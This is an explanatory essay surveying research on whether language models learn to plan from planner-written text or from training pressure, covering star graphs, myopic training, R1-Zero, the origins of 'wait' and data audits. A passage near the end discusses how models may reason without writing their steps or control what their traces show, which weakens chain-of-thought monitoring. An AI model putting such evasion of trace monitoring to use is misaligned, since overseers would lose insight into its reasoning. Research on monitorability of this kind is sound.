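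This last result is distillation of a planning method into a network, and it changes the answer to whether planner-made data is enough. The small network learned to look only three steps ahead from finished plans, but it learned to look further when it was trained on the working behind them. Human text contains both, since people write down proofs, deliberations and drafts as well as finished work. It also contains problems at every level of difficulty, which helps too. Chess games offer a similar range, with some positions one move from checkmate and others ten moves away, and this may partly explain why Leela could learn look-ahead from search results without seeing the search.

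### Whether reward repairs the failure

Star graphs allow a direct test of Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that reinforcement learning might encourage planning more than text training does. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) took models that had learned the Clever Hans cheat and trained them further on whether their routes were correct. Accuracy stayed at or below chance with three common methods: REINFORCE, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and DPO and RPO, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers.

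*PITA* (2025) repeated the comparison. On graphs with three branches and a path length of eight, GPT-2 Medium began at 33.2%. It scored 26.0% after REINFORCE, 33.5% after RPO and 0% after DPO.

A theorem in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, by Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), may explain why REINFORCE fails. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this kind of training has the same loss as ordinary training on the model's own correct answers. Each star graph has only one correct route, so the correct answers are the same kind of text that had already failed to teach the first step. Reward helped more in the graphs that Wang and colleagues studied, where many routes connect two points and the model could discover correct routes that weren't in its training data.

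Another approach did repair the failure. Zhou and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a separate value network to estimate, for each possible next token, how likely the finished route is to be correct. The estimates then adjust the model's probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × average of exp(reward/η),

where the average runs over the ways the original model might continue, and η controls how far the probabilities can move. Suppose the model gives each of three first steps a probability of one third, only one of them leads to a reward of 1, and η is 0.2. The correct step gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148, while the others keep a weight of 1. Its probability rises to 148/150, or about 99%. On the graphs where GPT-2 Medium had scored 33.2%, *PITA* reports 98.6% for this method and 99.9% for its own variant.

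The language model still picks a branch at random when used on its own. The look-ahead is in the value network, which learned from success and failure. The value network may have had an easier task, because its training examples include points close to the goal, where success is easy to predict, as well as points at the start.

Reward can also produce a search whose steps are visible in a network's output. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that is given the links of two chains and must output the last point of one of them. It can write other points first, but is rewarded only for the final answer. They prove that the network learns to write out the chain point by point if enough training problems start near the chain's end. Without those easy problems, its behaviour barely changes even after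 an exponentially long time. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for an agent exploring a tree. One attention head learns to avoid actions the agent has already tried, and another detects dead ends and triggers a step back.

The networks achieved both results without example searches to copy, but they didn't hold a plan internally. Following a chain takes only one lookup per step, and the exploring agent learned where a branch led by following it.

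### Training on routes that nobody planned

The Sokoban agent learned to plan without planner-made data, but it learned from reward. For language models, the narrower question is whether a transformer can learn to plan by predicting sequences that no planner wrote.

An experiment in the appendix of *Decision Transformer* (2021) came close to testing this. The training data was 1,000 random walks of ten steps each on a fixed graph with 20 nodes. Each step also included the return-to-go, which here is minus the number of steps left before the walk reached the goal. The transformer learned to predict both the moves and the returns-to-go. The researchers then had it generate walks with a high return, and its routes were close to the shortest possible.

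The method works because someone labels each walk afterwards by how well it turned out. Suppose that walks from point A reached the goal in two steps only when their next move was to B. A network trained to predict the labelled walks will learn that "A, two steps left" is followed by B, so asking it for a two-step route from A gets the right move, even though the walker never looked ahead. This resembles the writer who never plans a rhyme but throws away the lines that fail.

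The experiment shows that the outputs look planned, but it doesn't show what the network computes internally, because the researchers compared route lengths and didn't use probes or interventions. They also point out that a random walk may happen to contain the shortest route, in which case the network could simply reproduce it.

*Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) gives a small example in which the same approach fails. The training data has two walks. One goes from S up to point 1, down to point 2 and right to the goal, for a total of −3. The other goes from S directly right to point 2, then down to a bad ending, for a total of −11. A planner that knew where each move led would find the best route, which combines the two walks by going right to point 2 and then right to the goal, for −2. But in the data, moving right from S always came with a return of −11, so a model asked for a good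 return goes up.

Wang and colleagues examined the learned solution more closely. They generated routes by random walk on a graph of 100 points and trained a one-layer transformer to write a route from a given start to a given target. On the assumption that the prediction depends only on the target and the current point, which their experiments support, they prove that the best solution for ordinary training is a table of frequencies:

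P(next point k) = N(target, current, k) / Σ N(target, current, k′),

where N counts how often each combination occurs in the training routes and the sum runs over all next points k′. If eight training routes to point 9 passed through point 4, and six of them continued to point 5, the model goes from 4 to 5 with a probability of 75%.

Such a table can produce a correct route of many steps without representing any point between the current one and the target. But it can't combine routes. If the data contains routes from A to B and from B to C but no route towards C that passes through A, the table has no entry for the first move from A towards C. The random-walk studies therefore show that unplanned data can teach a transformer to write routes that look planned, but they don't show that it learned to plan.

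### Cutting the signal from later tokens

The other way to separate the two causes is to keep the text the same and change the training signal. In a transformer, later positions use the activations of earlier ones, so a failure to predict "rabbit" at the end of a line may come partly from what the network computed at the line break. Training therefore adjusts the computation at the line break to lower the loss on "rabbit" as well as the loss on the next word. The gradient is the quantity that determines how training adjusts the weights.

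In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) write the gradient as a sum over pairs of positions:

∇ℓ = Σ ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ, summed over all i and all j ≥ i,

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ is the adjustment that this loss calls for in the computation at position i. When i and j are equal, the term trains the network to predict the next token. When j is later than i, it trains the network to compute something at position i that will be useful at j. A text with 64 positions has 64 terms of the immediate kind and 2,016 that link an earlier position to a later loss. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes these as two jobs that every position has to do at once, predicting the next token and preparing a state for later positions to use.

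Myopic training removes all the terms in which j is later than i. Later positions can still use the activations of earlier ones, but training no longer reinforces earlier computations for being useful later.

Wu and colleagues use myopic training to separate two reasons why activations might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something that only later positions need. Breadcrumbs are features that help predict the next token and also happen to help later on. Information about "rabbit" at the line break is pre-caching if it has no bearing on the next word, "His", but could be a breadcrumb if it makes "His" easier to predict. Myopic training prevents pre-caching but not breadcrumbs, so the researchers measure the importance of pre-caching by how much higher the loss is after myopic training than after ordinary training, a difference they call the myopia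 gap.

They first built a task in which preparation should help. The network reads a stream of random numbers x, each with a random switch. Usually the switch is off, and the network should output the current x. With probability p the switch is on, and it should output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this well if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds up the stored values later. Without preparation, it has to compute ten sines at once in its second layer.

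The network with ordinary training learned to prepare. At p = 0.3, its loss (divided by p) was 0.003, compared with 1.03 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. A probe on the first layer's output could recover sin(10x) for the current number. Even at p = 0.01, where a given sine has less than a 10% chance of being used, the ordinary network's loss was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10.

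The inputs were random numbers, so the transformer could not have learned to compute in advance by imitating a planner. Pressure from later losses was enough to teach it this. However, it stored only an intermediate result for a later answer, which is much less than choosing a goal and working towards it.

Wu and colleagues also trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padding the numbers with zeros. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so a myopic network isn't trained to compute anything else at that position, while an ordinary network can use it to work on the product. With padding to ten digits, the ordinary network got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right. The myopic network got 5%, down from 39% with no extra padding.

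### Pre-caching in language

The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading past activations from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

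The myopia gap is 0.12, so the ordinary model gives the correct token about 13% more probability on average. The myopic model still gets about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. The version that borrowed its past activations could use all its own computation for the next token, yet it improved on the ordinary model by only 0.02. Preparing for later tokens evidently makes GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens at this scale.

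They then tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap widened as the models grew, which fits the finding in several rhyme studies that larger models plan more. But these models had already been through ordinary training, and the researchers only trained them further on 10 million short passages. Some pre-caching may have survived, which would make the gap too small, or larger models may have had more to relearn, which would make it too large. The direction of the trend is informative, but it doesn't measure how much pre-caching a large model would learn if trained from scratch.

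*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) later found a far larger gap in much smaller transformers, trained on children's stories that GPT-4 had written. The loss was 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. The gap of 0.76 means that the ordinary network gives the correct token about twice as much probability as the myopic one does. The importance of pre-caching must therefore depend on the data and the architecture as well as on size.

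A large gap isn't necessarily a sign of planning, either. Many useful mechanisms need two steps of attention. To predict what follows "A" in a passage where "A" has appeared before, a network can mark each token that came after an "A" and then look for the marked tokens later. The mark doesn't help with the prediction at the position where it is made, so myopic training doesn't reward the network for making it. Rofin and colleagues confirmed that myopic networks fail on an artificial task of this kind. The mark counts as pre-caching, but it is a kind of memory rather than a plan.

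They also identified a route Wu and colleagues hadn't considered, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps predict the next token at one position, training will strengthen the weights that compute it, and the network may then compute it at other positions where it has no immediate use. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, so a feature that survives it could be useless for predicting the next token at the position where researchers find it.

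Rofin and colleagues then tested whether pre-caching explains look-ahead in Gemma-2-2B. They trained a linear map on the model's activations to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. They also estimated how much each feature affected the model's later predictions compared with its prediction of the next token. The map relied less on features that looked more like pre-caching. They take this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs.

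That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary text but hard to extend to rhymes. The test averaged over general text, where a feature for an upcoming rhyme would rarely be active, and Gemma-2-2B seems to write couplets without planning the rhymes. Features with an unusually strong or weak effect on later tokens were more often related to code and other formal text, so code is a more promising place than prose to look for pre-caching.

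### What myopic training leaves in place

Myopic training isolates one kind of pressure, that on early positions to help later ones, but it doesn't change the training text. The passages that Wu and colleagues used for GPT-2 came from the web, and the children's stories came from another language model, so planners may have shaped the later tokens in both.

Suppose someone trained two models on the same poems, one normally and one myopically, and found a representation of "rabbit" at the line break only in the normal one. The loss on later words must then have produced that representation. But poets chose those words to fit a rhyme, so their gradient would carry the effects of the poets' planning back to the line break. The result would show how the plan got into the network, but not that the network would have planned if trained on other data.

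Finding "rabbit" in both models wouldn't be conclusive either. In the invented couplet from the second check, knowing the end word helps to predict "like a" after "His hunger was". Estimating the end word there would therefore help a myopic model predict the next words, and circuit sharing might make it estimate the end word at the line break too. The estimate would still be useful because the poets planned their lines.

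Rofin and colleagues measured the pressure from later tokens on data that nobody had planned, though neither they nor Wu and colleagues tested couplets. They trained a transformer on random legal games of Othello, a board game in which most squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. The network represented those squares anyway, though less accurately than the ones that mattered immediately. They then retrained it, tracking each part of the gradient, and found that the direct contribution of the next-move loss to these representations was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching made a small positive contribution, and circuit sharing appeared to make a larger one.

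So a transformer trained only to predict the next token can learn to store information for later, even when its training games consist of random moves. In Othello, that information describes the current board. It doesn't include a move the network has settled on, and with random players there would be no planned move to predict.

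## Fourth check: reasoning traces and what the base model had already read

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone can download. In its reasoning trace, such a model may set sub-goals, check results, identify mistakes and try another approach. Readers can see this planning without a probe. DeepSeek attributes much of it to reward rather than examples. If reward were the whole explanation, this planning would be the strongest evidence yet for the origin claim in a language model.

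### Two ways to get a model to write out its plans

Reward training applies reinforcement learning to a base model, using problems whose answers a program can check. Nobody shows the model how to reason. The alternative is to fine-tune the model on reasoning traces that another model wrote, using ordinary next-token training.

Fine-tuning on traces is distillation in the strict sense, and it comes closer to copying search than Leela's training did. For the puzzle of making 17 from the numbers 2, 5 and 7, a trace might read: "5 × 7 is 35, too big. 5 + 7 + 2 is 14, too small. Go back and multiply 2 by 5: 10 + 7 is 17." A training target like Leela's would record only that multiplying 2 by 5 is a good first move. The trace also contains the failed attempts, the verdict on each and the decision to start again, and the student learns to predict all of them. On star graphs, networks that had failed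 to learn planning from finished routes learned quickly from written-out backward traces.

A trace still leaves out some of the computation behind the teacher's choices. The teacher may have tried 2 × 5 third rather than tenth because of something in its activations that the trace doesn't include, so the student has to learn its own way of making such choices.

### How R1-Zero learned from reward

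The best-known test of reward training is R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Simple rules then scored each response for a correct answer and the right format, but not for how the model reasoned.

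The model wrote 16 responses to every question, and training compared them with one another. If response i has the score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores).

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0 (ignoring format). Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct responses more likely, token by token, and the wrong ones less likely. If "let me check" appears more often in correct responses, the model will write it more often. If all 16 responses are wrong, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. Reward can therefore only select among things the model already writes at least occasionally.

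Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew to thousands of tokens. Midway through one equation, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again. Guo and colleagues counted reflective words from a list that included "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

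A higher limit on response length may explain the timing of that last jump, because it gave the model more opportunity to write "wait". At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a response to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in accuracy and length to this change.

Growing length is weak evidence of learned reflection for another reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a form of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, that divides each response's contribution to training by its length. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens then incurs a quarter of the penalty per token of a 1,000-token wrong answer, so the model can reduce this penalty by making wrong answers longer. When Liu and colleagues removed this bias, wrong answers stopped growing longer and longer, and the model reasoned just as well.

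### What its base model had read

Guo and colleagues write that pure reinforcement learning can bring out reasoning without human-labelled examples, which is a fair description of the reward stage. They also describe, in an appendix, the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek had already trained the base model.

The base model's training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data. But some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and Guo and colleagues accept that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. They add that the large share of mathematics and code in the text exposed it to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". They think this exposure allowed the model to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select from.

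By its developer's own account, R1-Zero does not meet the standard of the origin claim, because planners, including other language models, wrote much of the text its base model was trained on.

The base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so the OpenAI answers in its training text probably came from ordinary chat models. Guo and colleagues note that these models rarely backtrack or reconsider. If the base model learned to backtrack from examples, it probably learned this more from human writing than from model outputs.

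Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already showed self-reflection. They gave it 500 competition-style mathematics questions in the prompt format used for R1-Zero, searched the responses with both a keyword list and a language model, and found a fair amount of self-reflection. In response to a question about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "awkward silence" between asterisks, followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The words between asterisks look more like an internet comment than a chat model's answer. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

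So reward made self-correction more frequent in R1-Zero but did not introduce it. It is harder to tell whether reward could have introduced it, because DeepSeek had no version of the base model trained without text in which people change their minds.

### A control run on an older base model

DeepSeek did try to exclude one source, traces from reasoning models. Guo and colleagues applied about 10,000 steps of reward training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model they chose because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before o1.

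| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | not reported |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after reward training | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The gain is large, and traces from o1 can't explain it. It even holds on the 2025 competition, which took place after the base model's release. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies on its own through reinforcement learning.

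The results support a narrower claim. They are accuracy scores and don't include counts of how often the model checked its work or backtracked. A model can become far more accurate without visibly doing either. The comparison is with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, not the base model. The release date rules out only one kind of teacher, so Qwen2-Math-7B's training data could still have included human solutions and step-by-step answers from chat models.

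There is some reason to suspect that it did. Liu and colleagues found that the next generation, Qwen2.5-Math, answered questions best with no prompt format. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests this way, compared with 23.8% when the prompt included four worked examples. Its developers had used chat-style questions and answers in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained on each question and its answer as one continuous text. A base model trained that way has already had something close to fine-tuning on worked solutions. This doesn't prove that Qwen2-Math was trained the same way, but it is a good reason not to assume that a base model has had no such training.

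DeepSeek's earlier failures also suggest that the base model matters. Its first attempts at reward training, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. The team saw substantial gains only after moving to larger base models.

### R1 and the models that learned from it

R1, the model that DeepSeek released for general use, is a worse test case than R1-Zero because it learned from examples as well as from reward, so a thoughtful passage from R1 can't be quoted as a product of reward alone. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more in the same way, and fine-tuned the base model on thousands of the results before any reward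 training. R1's traces use "I" where R1-Zero's tended to use "we" or no first-person pronoun. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's vivid style of reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering choices.

DeepSeek trained the next generation of students only by fine-tuning, with no reward training. It used about 800,000 examples, totaling about 4.3 billion tokens, to fine-tune six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Roughly 600,000 of the examples were reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1, and DeepSeek kept only traces that reached a correct answer. Even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score.

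Guo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on base models of the same size and family.

| Training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, for more than 10,000 steps | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

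Copying a good reasoner evidently works better for a small model than learning from reward. It is also far cheaper, so developers have a strong incentive to do it. The origin claim is false for every model trained this way.

One of the creative writing examples asks for a short poem that ends "was tentacles all along". Its trace starts with the choice of an undersea setting, followed by a rhyme scheme, an outline of the stanzas and a way to build suspense for the last line. A student trained on this example is given the full plan before the poem, whereas most human poems come without such a plan.

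### Where "wait" comes from

R1-Zero's training data is not public, but some developers publish far more. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) used models from these developers to trace the word "wait" through successive stages of training. They sampled solutions to the MATH-500 problems from 120 models and checkpoints, and counted a model as using "wait" if the word appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

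| Training | Models that use "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, from a base model that doesn't use it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, from a base model that doesn't use it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reward, from a model that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The models in the first row did learn, and their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Open-Reasoner-Zero, with 32 billion parameters, went from 10.8% to 91.4%, though the starting figure is low partly because of the prompt format. It wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens, and similar phrases, such as "hmm" or "hold on", did not take its place.

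The exception started from Qwen3-4B-Base and reached a rate of 0.29. The base model's developers had increased the share of reasoning text and synthetic data late in pretraining, but it is unclear from their description whether this included reasoning traces. Kou and colleagues suspect that the behavior was already latent in the base model.

OLMo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, has the most informative training history. That history includes a run called RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did.

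| Stage of OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After RL-Zero | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The word first appeared during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected data that included reasoning traces. Reward then more than doubled the rate of self-correction, so someone who looked only at the last two rows might well conclude that the model had learned to self-correct from reward.

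Reward training did change how the model used "wait", although it refined a habit the model already had. Kou and colleagues gave the model half-finished solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The base model wrote it after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct passages. After reward training, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become much better at reacting to real mistakes and only slightly more prone to false alarms.

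Reward can also remove such a habit. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", which led it to use the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of their own reward training, the word did not appear once in 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A run with a longer length limit gave nearly the same result, so pressure to be brief wasn't the cause. Applying the same recipe to OLMo 3's base model didn't increase the word's frequency either. The effect of reward on an inherited habit seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

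The evidence so far concerns only the word "wait", and a model can check its work without writing "wait" or write it without checking anything. The behaviour itself is harder to measure. Kou and colleagues asked a language model to judge which sentences revised an earlier step, and by its labels, revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% during RL-Zero. Human experts who labelled the same sentences found a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%.

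### What the base model can already do

Other studies tested whether models could recognise mistakes, rather than whether they used the word. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton and colleagues, 2025) gave models reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". Models with no reward training could recognise the mistake, and this ability was present throughout pretraining. The prompt helped them, since "Wait," strongly hints that something is wrong, but a model with no ability to find errors would gain little from the hint.

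*From Emergence to Control* (2025) compares activations in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with those in the same-sized student that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The base model rarely wrote anything reflective, yet its activations already differed between reflective and non-reflective states. This difference, like a good probe score, doesn't show that the model uses the information. The comparison may also mix the effects of distillation with those of extra training in mathematics, because the paper names the general Qwen2.5-1.5B as the student's parent, whereas DeepSeek lists the math-trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

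If the raw material comes from the base model, adding more of it should help reward training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a number puzzle of the same kind as making 17 from 2, 5 and 7. They concentrated on four behaviours. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), which borrows the list, defines them roughly as follows:

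- Verification is checking each step of a solution.
- Backtracking is returning to an earlier stage to correct a mistake or try another path.
- Subgoal setting is breaking a problem into smaller goals.
- Backward chaining is starting from the desired outcome and working out what must come before it.

Models that rarely showed these behaviours improved little when trained with reward. After a little fine-tuning on examples of them, the same models improved substantially from reward training. Backtracking and verification mattered most. Examples that ended in wrong answers prepared a model about as well as correct ones, so the model must have been learning how to search rather than which solutions to copy.

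This experiment is an intervention, so it supports a causal claim more firmly than a comparison of finished models does. In Countdown, examples of search made reward training work where it had otherwise achieved little. The result doesn't show that such examples are always necessary. The Sokoban agent learned without any, though its task gave it rewards along the way.

### Whether reward widens what a model can solve

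In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reward-trained models can solve problems that their base models can't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

An invented example shows why k matters. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After reward training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, training raises the expected score from 2% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each one (1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92), while the trained model still solves only the first.

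Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every benchmark they tested, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of university-level problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

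With many attempts, a model can get some answers right by lucky guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the responses to the hardest school-level problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly at least once and had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model produced one for 23 of 25. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

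By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring new reasoning patterns into a model, whereas current reward training makes the model better at finding patterns it already has.

A good reply to this is that reward training could combine decisions the base model already makes into solutions that are, for practical purposes, new. Suppose a problem takes five good decisions in a row and the base model makes each with a probability of 10%. It will solve the problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. Reward training on easier problems, which take only one or two of these decisions, could raise each probability to 90%. The model would then solve the hard problem 59% of the time. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that easy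 problems let a network learn long chains from reward, which suggests that this can happen.

In the runs that Yue and colleagues studied, reward training mostly didn't take models past what their base models could do, but those runs were fairly small. In their controlled experiments, the model wrote 8 responses to each question, and raising this to 32 improved pass@k slightly. They leave open whether much more reward training would take a model past its base. The star-graph results are another reason for caution, because the usual kinds of reward training left those models no better than chance.

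The reply has limited bearing on the origin claim because, even if reward builds new combinations, the individual decisions came from a model that had already read many examples of people making them. The reply does support the autonomy claim, because a model has gone beyond its teachers if it combines the steps it learned from them into longer plans than they wrote.

### Written plans and plans in activations

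None of this bears directly on the "rabbit" at the line break. A reasoning trace becomes part of the model's input. Once a model has written that its poem will end with tentacles, it can attend to that sentence later, so it doesn't have to keep the ending in its activations. A model might therefore write excellent plans without forming any plan representation. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" without writing a plan, and the Sokoban agent can't produce text.

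The written account can also differ from the computation, as it did when Claude described adding by carrying the one. Finding that a model's traces came from another model therefore doesn't establish where its internal look-ahead came from. Traces and internal look-ahead can even respond to different stages of training. Instruction tuning seemed to refine the internal planning of Gemma-2-2B, which writes no reasoning trace.

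OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) separates the two more systematically. ("Chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace.) The study measures how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Unwritten reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as one choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Control over written reasoning could increase with reward training and with training on text from other models.

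A collection of evidence on LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, points the same way. draganover (2026) argues that lower perplexity consistently makes models better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and that this makes them harder to monitor through their traces.

This is a reason to look for the source of what models do internally in pretraining rather than in reward. But it can't separate the effect of training pressure from the effect of the data, because a lower perplexity means a closer match to what people wrote.

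OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. This is stronger evidence, because such changes add no text for the model to imitate. draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token, much as the Sokoban agent did before each move. Even so, a model that solves a problem without written steps may not be holding a plan.

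### How to audit what a model has read

The easiest thing to check is when a base model's training text ends. If it ends before September 2024, it can't contain traces from o1 or its successors. If it ends before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, it contains little text from chat models, although some text from earlier language models was already on the web. The date applies only to the base model's training, and a developer can later fine-tune that model on newer traces.

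The next thing to look for is a stage-by-stage description of the data. A model pretrained with "no synthetic data" may still have been trained on a great deal of machine-written text, as DeepSeek's account of its web pages shows. Mid-training deserves the most attention because it comes before the reward stage and many people still call the result a base model. The word "wait" entered OLMo 3 during mid-training.

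Filtering of training data is easy to overlook. *DESIGNER* (2025) contains a prompt that asks a language model to score web text out of five, with one point each for reasoning, explicit sub-goals, verification, backtracking and working backwards from a goal. A developer who keeps only the high-scoring pages can truthfully say that people wrote every word, but the model will have read far more visible planning than ordinary web text contains.

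Where the description is vague, an auditor can sample from the base model before any reward training and count how often it corrects itself. The sample has to be large, because a few dozen responses would show very little. If "wait" never appears in 424,000 tokens, roughly the amount Kou and colleagues had for one of their base models, the true rate is very probably below 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. The prompt also affects the count. OLMo 3's base model almost never wrote "wait" under one benchmark's standard prompt but wrote it very often under others.

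Undisclosed distillation between companies is the hardest case. A developer can collect another company's outputs through its public service, train on them and never mention it. Traces do carry marks of their source. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a model fine-tuned on traces, hardly ever writes "wait" but opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" extremely often, and Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that such habits pass from teacher to student. *Your thoughts tell who you are* tries to identify models from their patterns of reasoning. A resemblance could justify suspicion, but it couldn't show whether the developer copied a rival on purpose or picked up the rival's answers from the web. The absence of a resemblance wouldn't rule out distillation either, since a developer can rewrite traces before training on them, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's. Only the training records could settle the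 question. Without them, it is sensible to assume that a closed model has learned from other models.

A more drastic precaution is to train a model only on old text, such as books and newspapers printed before 1930, which no language model can have written. An auditor would still have to check for modern introductions in scanned editions, wrongly dated documents, and later fine-tuning on instructions that a current model wrote. The model would also be weaker, because far less old text survives than the modern web contains, and a failure to plan would be hard to interpret.

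A model trained only on old text would still have seen many examples of human planning. In "The Philosophy of Composition" (1846), Edgar Allan Poe claims that he chose the refrain "Nevermore" before writing a line of "The Raven", and that he wrote the climactic stanza first. Old books are also full of proofs, chess analyses and accounts of military campaigns, many with the reasoning spelled out. If reward training taught an old-text model to correct itself, that would rule out other language models as the source of the behavior, but the model could still have learned it from those books.

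## How to design a decisive test, and how existing studies score

A decisive test of the origin claim needs text that nobody planned, which rules out even old books. It also needs four groups of models, so that it can vary whether planners made the training data separately from whether the training rewards looking ahead.

### What each explanation predicts

| Training data | Training pressure | If planning is copied | If it comes from pressure | If it needs both |
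|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned | No need to look ahead | No planning | No planning | No planning |
| Unplanned | Rewards looking ahead | No planning | Planning | No planning |
| Planner-made | No need to look ahead | Planning | No planning | No planning |
| Planner-made | Rewards looking ahead | Planning | Planning | Planning |

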